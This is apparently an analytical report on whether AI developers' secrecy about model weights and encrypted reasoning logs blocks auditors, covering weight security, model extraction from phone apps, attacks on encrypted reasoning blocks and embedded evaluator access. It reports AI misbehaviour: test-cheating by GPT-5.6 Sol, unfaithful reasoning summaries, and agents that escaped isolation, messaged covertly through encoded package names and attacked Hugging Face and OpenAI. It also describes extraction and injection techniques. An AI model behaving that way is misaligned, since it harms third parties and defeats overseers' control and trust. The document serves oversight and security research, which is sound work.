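Anthropic presented this as early research, so it does not show how the company stores its weights today. One gap was that not all AI chips could protect the decrypted data in their own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains how newer NVIDIA chips do this with a protected area of memory that the machine's operator cannot read.

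In mid-2024 RAND considered this technology promising but not ready for production. Companies have since begun to offer it. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI developer Cohere describes the company's service for running models in protected hardware. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the company operating the computers must not see the unencrypted weights or the keys. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

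The main reason for protecting weights in this way is to prevent theft. A thief avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, using only computing power and the architecture. When RAND wrote its report, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, and arguably two had.

Anthropic's ten controls fit this explanation. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take more than two days, which would give the company time to notice. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the rate limit as more specific to guarding weights than Anthropic's other measures, many of which are common practice elsewhere. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk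 Report* says the programme is meant to stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, whom the company believes no leading developer can yet stop.

Corporate spies are on that list, so premise 2 is right that rivals are part of the concern. Zhu and colleagues likewise say that developers keep their models closed to protect their training investment and competitive advantage. But rivals who decoded the Word format still had to write a word processor, while obtaining a model's weights would give them most of the finished product. Developers would therefore have good reason to guard the weights even if they did not care about compatibility. The security reason is also stronger here than in most of the software disputes, because a stolen model can do harm that the developer can no longer prevent.

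A secret format would add little protection, since a thief could decode the file the same way the first auditor would. Encryption adds much more, but it doesn't have to keep auditors out. If the developer agreed, the key server could approve an auditor's program, and Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers.

### Models on phones and in browsers

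Some companies distribute their models to users. For example, an app that recognises faces offline needs the weights on the phone. The history of secret software formats suggests that secrecy fails when outsiders hold the data, and these models are a good test of that.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. The study identified encrypted models by measuring how random their bytes looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. In 602 of the apps with models (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

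The researchers then tried to get past the encryption. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so they ran apps on their own phones and copied the model from memory, usually just as the app was about to discard it. They selected 82 apps and activated the model in 29. Many of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper gives 66%). Other apps contained the same models, which brought the number of exposed apps to 347.

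Extra layers of encryption did little to protect the models. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the researchers still found the models in memory. Another app ran its model inside a built-in web browser, using encrypted code to decrypt it. The researchers' usual method failed, so they copied a large section of the app's memory and found the model there. An ordinary web page that runs a model on the visitor's computer has the same weakness, because it must send the weights to that computer.

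Some of the recovered models were in proprietary formats belonging to Baidu and Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software. When Sun and colleagues could not interpret a format, they looked for a block of memory exactly as large as the encrypted file. A match is good evidence that they had found the model, but it does not show that they could read it. A thief may not need to read the model. Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one type of licence, and someone who copied both the model and the software that runs it could avoid the fee without understanding either. But an auditor who wants to know how the model works has to decode it. In this case, a secret format may hinder auditors more than the thieves it is supposed to stop, which is a problem for premise 4.

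The study is almost seven years old, and the models it recovered were tiny by current standards. The largest was 20 MB, about a hundred-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte model. More recent work suggests the basic weakness remains. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) reports recovering a model from SafetyCore, a Google component that checks images on Android phones for sensitive content, by examining the stored files. It adds that encryption would not have been enough, because most programs that run such models are open source and an attacker can easily find the function that loads the model.

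*TZ-LLM* (2025) raises the same concern about language models on phones, whose owners can remove the manufacturer's restrictions and inspect the memory. It proposes running the model in a protected part of the phone's processor. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting only part of the weights and keeping the keys in protected hardware. This is meant to resist known attacks in practice, without a guarantee that the weights can't be recovered. If phone makers adopt such methods widely, auditors could have a model's file and still need the developer's permission to read it.

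## Encrypted reasoning in AI logs

Customers of the leading AI developers already hold data that only the developer can decrypt. When a model reasons before it answers, the developer often sends the customer the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer stores it in its own logs. A photographer with one of Nikon's encrypted raw files is in much the same position. Logs are therefore the closest match to the software cases, and a fairer test of premises 2 and 3 than weights, which outsiders rarely receive.

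### What customers receive

Suppose a railway's booking program uses a model to check whether Ann, who is 40, qualifies for a youth fare. The railway's log will contain the question and the model's answer, "No". Between them, the log may also contain a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted reasoning block, a long string of random-looking characters that holds the full reasoning.

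Anthropic puts the encrypted reasoning and its summary, which a second model writes, in what it calls a thinking block. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, customers can choose whether to receive the summary, but no setting returns the raw reasoning. The newer models leave out the summary by default, which Anthropic says makes the visible answer start sooner. Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they see any of it.

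Some users learn that the reasoning is encrypted only when they open their logs. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a user of Anthropic's programming tool describes searching the logs on their own computer for the model's reasoning. The user found a 600-character encrypted string instead of text.

OpenAI normally keeps the reasoning on its own servers and gives the customer an identifier for it. Customers who have told the company to store nothing get an encrypted block instead, and OpenAI now sends this by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that when a customer sends the block back with the next request, OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it and discards it. In an example from the guide, a request for a joke produced 148 tokens (the short pieces in which a model processes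 text), of which 128 were hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reference pages also list encrypted content for "compaction" items, which condense a long conversation to save space.

Google calls its encrypted blocks thought signatures. Google's *Thought Signatures* instructs programmers to send them back exactly as received, and Gemini 3 models reject some requests if a signature is missing. Customers can also request readable summaries, and Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese guide to the same models, provides sample code for doing so.

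### What is in a block and what it does

The fullest outside description comes from Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. A block typically has four parts:

- The header may identify the model, the type and version of the block, and the encryption key.
- The nonce is a number that the developer uses only once, so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results.
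- The ciphertext is the encrypted reasoning itself.
- The authentication tag is a short value that the developer computes from the rest of the block with a secret key.

This design keeps the text secret and detects changes to it. The tag works like the toy checksum with its secret constant of 17, except that nobody could guess the secret. If the railway somehow altered the reasoning so that Ann was 24, the tag would no longer match and the developer would reject the block. The check matters because the model continues from any reasoning it receives as if it had produced that reasoning itself.

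The third function is to spare the developer from storing the reasoning. If the railway next asks "What about her son?", the model may answer better with its earlier reasoning, and a developer that has kept no copy needs the customer to send it back. OpenAI found that returning earlier reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs.

A developer could send the reasoning as readable text with an authentication tag and still detect changes without storing anything. Developers need encryption only to keep the reasoning secret. By the tests used in the software cases to distinguish deliberate from accidental obscurity, they hide it on purpose.

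Customers depend on the developer's check to keep their own records usable. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026, some customers who moved Claude conversations between cloud platforms got error messages because blocks failed verification.

As of July 2026, no provider had described its cryptography in detail. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) inferred what he could from outside. He found that the encrypted blocks grew when the model reasoned for longer, and that changing any of the encrypted part produced an error. He partly guessed the layout of OpenAI's blocks, based on a public standard called Fernet. Anthropic calls its encrypted field a "signature", but Green found no sign of an actual signature in it.

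A full specification of these blocks would let outsiders judge how well they protect the data, but outsiders still couldn't read them without the key. Premise 3 is therefore correct that outsiders can't read the reasoning in these logs, but incorrect that a secret format is the reason.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, explains why the company decided to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. OpenAI argued that it could monitor hidden reasoning for signs that a model is manipulating a user, for example, but only if it had not trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things OpenAI doesn't want users to see. The company also cited "competitive advantage" as a factor and acknowledged that the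 decision had disadvantages.

The monitoring argument is a good reason to leave a model's reasoning unpolished and a fair reason to hide it from the public, but no reason to hide it from auditors, who would be doing the monitoring. OpenAI's later paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) strengthens the case for giving auditors access, since it states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The argument also points to a danger in forcing developers to publish raw reasoning, because they might then train their models to reason more presentably, and auditors would learn less from it.

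Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and read the models' reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) describes this reasoning as meant for analysis and safety research. OpenAI warns that it may contain harmful content or reveal a deployer's private instructions, and asks deployers to show their users a filtered summary instead. OpenAI does not offer the raw reasoning of the models it runs on its own computers.

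OpenAI therefore trusts a company that runs gpt-oss to filter the reasoning, but not a company that rents its best models. Competition explains this better than harmful content does, because the rented models are the ones most worth copying. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so a concern about harmful content would apply to its reasoning too. But the comparison is imperfect, because a more capable model's reasoning could be more dangerous, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden the reasoning of a model that runs on other people's machines.

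Anthropic is more direct about its commercial motive. In *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, it writes that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, which it says often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It adds a safety argument, that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The page also mentions that reasoning can contain private information.

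Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned only summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude. Microsoft similarly stopped disclosing how its server software communicated once it was well established in the market. Anthropic may have had a different reason for the change, since the threat of distillation could have grown over the same period.

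Reasoning is valuable to someone copying a model because the copy can learn the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer itself. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed approximate reasoning for 10,000 questions from the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. Summaries can therefore help with copying too, and the real reasoning would presumably help more.

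AI companies are worried enough about distillation to cooperate with their rivals. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They were doing this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) added that the companies saw a possible threat to national security, while Chinese state media saw American anxiety about China's progress. This cooperation between direct competitors to keep out imitators differs from the software disputes, in which publishers mostly closed their formats against each other.

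Encrypted blocks somewhat reduce compatibility. A railway that switches from Claude to a rival's model mid-conversation can keep the messages but not the reasoning. However, Anthropic also stops some of its own models from reading each other's blocks. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read those of Claude Fable 5.1. A company that only wanted to tie customers to its products would have no reason to do that, but it makes sense as a defence against copying. Premise 2 is correct in that the motive is largely commercial, but wrong if "same" means developers fear compatible products.

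### What outsiders managed to read

Green tried to read the blocks in May 2026 and mostly failed. Green did not break the encryption, but found that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks in other conversations and even other accounts, which suggested that each company used a single key for all its customers. In one test, a social security number from the hidden reasoning in one account appeared in an answer to another account. Green also showed that the length of the reasoning can reveal something about its contents.

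Green reported these findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation, which Green considered reasonable. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts, though he could not say exactly what harm this reuse might cause.

In early July, Panfilov and colleagues recovered readable reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They exploited weaknesses in how the companies' services handled encrypted reasoning blocks, and never obtained a key. Decoding 10,000 reasoning traces this way would have cost about $720.

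The researchers also collected logs of 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent is a program in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. The logs contained 315,320 encrypted blocks, which the researchers decoded and searched with another model. They found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to online services.

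Much of the personal information belonged to people invented for benchmark tests, but real users' sessions contained 62 access keys for online services, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Nearly 5% of the sessions exposed at least one sensitive item, although only 0.3% of the blocks contained one.

Some users had probably tried to remove these secrets. Of 704 sensitive items in the blocks from real sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. The user may have deleted them from the text before publishing, or the model may have drawn them from its stored memory of earlier conversations. Often, the user had asked the model to clean up the log, and the model listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning in order to remove them, leaving a copy the user could not see.

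The researchers could not check the decoded reasoning against the original, because developers never publish it. Instead they gave models 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, decoded the reasoning and compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the developer billed. The two numbers were close for most problems. This suggests that the decoded text was roughly complete, but text of the right length can still contain the wrong words. The 640 sensitive items that did appear in the visible conversation are better evidence, because a decoder that was making up text would be unlikely to produce a user's actual password.

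The decoded text also let researchers check the developers' summaries. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly calculation. In the decoded reasoning, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any calculation. A reader of the summary would have thought the model had worked out the answer, when it may have remembered it. Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but give no rate.

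Some of the reasoning traces support the developers' case for secrecy. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, but its hidden reasoning described how thieves steal particular cars. A few traces from OpenAI's models were barely legible, so they would have been of limited use to an auditor even without encryption.

Panfilov and colleagues told the developers before publishing, and by August their attack no longer worked on any of the three companies' services. Anthropic has published the most detail about its changes:

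| Anthropic's rule | What it prevents | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier conversation must be unchanged when a block comes back | Using a block in an altered conversation | All accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; on four other models, accounts opened from 31 August 2026 |
| Only the account that created a block, or a linked one, can use it | Using blocks from someone else's published log | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
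| A model can use blocks from only certain other models | Passing a stronger model's reasoning to one with weaker safeguards | Varies by model |

OpenAI's documentation now limits the reuse of reasoning to models of the same family. In July, GPT-5.6 models still accepted reasoning blocks from earlier generations.

The first of Anthropic's rules also affects honest customers. Many programs shorten or rewrite the early part of a long conversation to save space, and some of these now get an error. Customers can have Anthropic drop the affected blocks instead, but the model then continues without that reasoning, which can cost more.

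### Who cannot read the logs

Encrypted reasoning can prevent a deployer from finding out why an incident happened. Suppose the railway's model cancels 300 bookings overnight. The log contains the railway's instructions, the passengers' messages and every cancellation command, so the railway can establish what happened. But it can't read the model's reasoning to find out why. It may have only encrypted blocks unless it asked for summaries at the time, and a summary might leave out the step that mattered. A legal duty to keep logs would not help, because the railway already has the logs and still can't read the reasoning.

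Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could make a model misbehave by hiding a malicious instruction in an encrypted reasoning block. In their demonstration, a user asked for a script to edit a presentation. The model wrote one that also uploaded the file to the attacker's server, and nothing in the readable conversation explained why.

The railway could also rerun the conversation with one instruction changed to see whether the model still cancels the bookings. On models with Anthropic's new check, however, changing an instruction invalidates every reasoning block after it. The railway can rerun the conversation without those blocks, but that tests a different situation. An outside expert with a separate account may have the same problem even without changing anything, because the service silently drops blocks from unlinked accounts.

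The railway could ask the developer for help. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* referred customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to the company's sales team. The railway would then be in much the same position as the Dutch police who depended on Tesla to interpret its logs, except that it would know what to ask for, because the blocks show that the reasoning exists and roughly how long it is. Without the key, though, it could not check that the text it received was the text in the block, which would matter if the railway and the developer were blaming each other.

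An academic who studies published agent logs has other people's encrypted reasoning blocks and no contract with the developer. Outsiders could read such blocks for a short time in 2026, which is how Panfilov and colleagues got their evidence about unfaithful summaries. The repairs that protect users' passwords now also prevent academics from repeating that work.

Future logs may also contain fewer reasoning blocks. Panfilov and colleagues advise people to remove all reasoning blocks before publishing a log if the agent handled anything private. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the programmers' guide to the new rules, similarly advises removing a secret from a conversation by deleting every reasoning block after the first place the secret appears. This is sensible for privacy, and researchers lose little as long as they can't read the blocks.

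Academics can study the readable reasoning of gpt-oss instead, but their findings may not apply to the leading closed models. Academics are the worst off of these three investigators, and premise 3 describes them best.

**An auditor with an agreement** doesn't need to decrypt anything, because the developer supplies the readable text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

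In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had again supplied raw reasoning, this time for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden answers. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success, so the result depended heavily on catching the cheating. METR does not say how much the raw reasoning helped it catch the cheating, but it did observe the model reasoning about the test environment. METR also welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the reasoning, which OpenAI had used in 2024 to justify hiding that reasoning.

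Under the agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's earlier report on GPT-5 had a similar limit. Lucas Sato of METR said the published version left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

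Premise 4 therefore fails for METR, which could read what a competitor could not. It holds for an auditor without an agreement, who gets the same material from the developer as a competitor does. In both cases, what the auditor can read depends on the developer's consent, and skill at decoding makes little difference.

### How the five predictions fared

The history of software suggested that the companies with the most to lose from compatibility would hide their formats. As predicted, the developers of the leading AI models hide their models' reasoning, but they do it to protect their lead over imitators rather than to prevent compatibility.

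It also suggested that secrecy fails where outsiders hold the data. Secrecy did fail in July 2026, but only briefly. Coffin's decoder for Nikon's white balance kept working on every file photographers already had, because Nikon could not change those files. Reading a reasoning block requires the developer's service, so the developer can close a gap for all existing blocks at once. Panfilov and colleagues expect some weakness to remain, because a model must have access to the decrypted reasoning to continue from it. If they are right, there will be more leaks, but each may last only until the developer notices it.

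Publishers whose secrets leaked turned to authentication, contracts or complexity, and AI developers have clearly used the first two. Anthropic added checks on conversations and accounts, much as Apple replaced its broken checksum. Anthropic's terms of service also prohibit unauthorised distillation. Green called Anthropic's block format "wildly overcomplicated", but there is no evidence that Anthropic made it complicated to deter anyone.

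The predicted late and incomplete disclosure has not happened for the public. When Panfilov and colleagues reported the weakness, developers protected the reasoning better instead of releasing it, and METR received access through voluntary agreements. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so that many more people could check it. This would resemble Microsoft's late publication of the Excel 97 format, when the secret was worth much less.

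Developers have also cited security, as predicted, with better evidence than most of the software publishers had. The passwords and the advice on stealing cars were real hazards. But encryption caused part of the privacy problem, since users published secrets they could not see. A developer concerned only with privacy could show customers the reasoning from their own accounts and publish a description of its cryptography. Fear of distillation explains why a developer would withhold the reasoning, but not why it would withhold the description.

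## What auditors of AI models need and what they are given

OpenAI let METR read model reasoning that customers receive only in encrypted form. Under Premise 4, auditors are in the same position as rivals. Whether that is true depends on how often developers grant auditors terms like METR's and whether those terms give auditors what they need.

### What an audit requires

Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", in which auditors need more access to reach greater certainty. At level 1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the whole company. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term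 goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The proposed access goes well beyond black-, grey- and white-box access to the model. Auditors should also be able to examine how the company trains models and allocates computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Source code also matters for understanding how the company's safeguards and monitoring systems work.

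A secret format could close off only the material that is stored in files, such as weights and logs, and not interviews. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who examine one component in isolation can reach the wrong conclusion about the company, because harm can arise from a model that the company never releases.

Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues against testing only the final version before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Many of the risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that detects a test may also behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's engines did.

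### An experiment on the value of access

Simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues give some idea of how much an audit improves when the auditor has more access to the model. Small neural networks, called probes, stood in for the auditor. The researchers varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts it could use, and its size, which represented computing power.

| | Estimating bias | Detecting false reports | Detecting lies |
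|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
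| Size of probe (adjustable numbers) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier here is a program that sorts cases into two classes. The probe's access increased in steps. At the lowest step, it received only the model's prediction or reply. The next step added the numbers behind that answer, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. Later steps added the activations of the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

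**Estimating bias.** The gap to be estimated is

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

If a bank's model gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.50, the gap is 0.10. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference in the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

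**Detecting false reports.** Suppose an auditor submits one person's details and the developer secretly returns the model's answer for someone else. Goyal and colleagues chose these substitutes to be hard to spot. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random false report as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

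A probe that saw only the prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how much data it had. Averaged over all probe sizes and amounts of data, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The gain from the layer nearest the input probably came from details of the input that later layers had lost. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model. A dishonest developer could try to fake the activations too, but would have to make several layers consistent with each other, which is harder than changing one answer.

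**Detecting lies.** The researchers used transcripts in which the model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

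More transcripts could partly make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. Probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding one layer thus helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral and only 0.08 for Gemma. More data could make up for the missing layers on Mistral. A rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little access for another.

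The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new ones. On one new kind, the Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is a better guide to real audits than 0.99.

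The experiment supports Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough, but only for some tasks. It also weakens the comparison with secret formats, because an auditor whose probe uses one hidden layer does not need a file of weights. The developer can run the model and hand over the activations, and could specify the format of those few numbers on a single page.

The experiment is a limited guide to audits in 2026. The classifiers had only five inputs, the lies came from a benchmark, and a different method might do better with the same resources. The experiment also tested no access beyond activations, so the results cannot show what an auditor gains from weights, training data, logs or interviews.

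A 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, offers some evidence on whether auditors need weights and training data. The organisers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access, the developer's ordinary online interface, did not. The game involved only one model and one unsuccessful team. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

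### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. The agents should have been isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what outsiders could see afterwards. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

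OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, so encryption was not an obstacle. They also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' improvised message board. The agents had written messages as folder names in a store of software packages and split files into hundreds or thousands of encoded pieces. This format was undocumented because no one had meant to create it. The investigators reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files, with a few thousand left unclassified.

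A second problem of this kind was that the transcripts did not show when each action took place. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Both problems made more work for the investigators but did not stop them.

Time was a bigger problem. Three people with six days each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators in its analysis.

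The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not rerun a situation with one detail changed to see what the model would do. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, and OpenAI presumably still had the encryption key.

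OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, covering what the agents did, how they collaborated, what reasons they gave and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the official start, though nearly all of its transcripts date from 7 July or later. By either account, the investigation left out the week after 13 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

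OpenAI was helpful within those limits. It let the team question nine researchers and invited the team back twice, the second time to provide a much fuller set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

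No reporting law forced OpenAI to admit any of them. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 did not require a report because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. By contrast, a Dutch prosecutor could summon Tesla to hand over the requested signals.

### Working inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices for longer periods, partly to meet voluntary commitments to the White House. These arrangements are the best test of whether auditors can get access that competitors are denied.

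Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic said it aimed to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

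OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too, on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations:

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
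| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may receive, depending on their needs. The list includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible engineers, none of which a competitor could expect to see. As written, the access described is close to what Brundage and colleagues want for level 2.

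*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The access covers selected tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which would be valuable evidence of where audits stall.

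In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Von Arx argued that employees "tell you what you're missing". The Dutch laboratory had the same difficulty with Tesla, because it could not request records it did not know about.

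OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because OpenAI could give assessors deep access to a few things and no access to others.

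Apollo's agreement with OpenAI soon led to a public dispute. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had listed four areas to examine, which were training, evaluations, internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI pointed out that the agreement included models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might leave Apollo without a definite result.

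OpenAI's November description, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives some support to Apollo. It lists four claims for Apollo to assess in two stages and mentions public and unreleased models in the plural, which sounds like more than one part of one model's training. But OpenAI promises only "selected" models and "relevant" training data, and it lists the access for the first stage alone. The public statements do not show whether Meinke was describing a narrow start that OpenAI intends to widen or a permanent limit.

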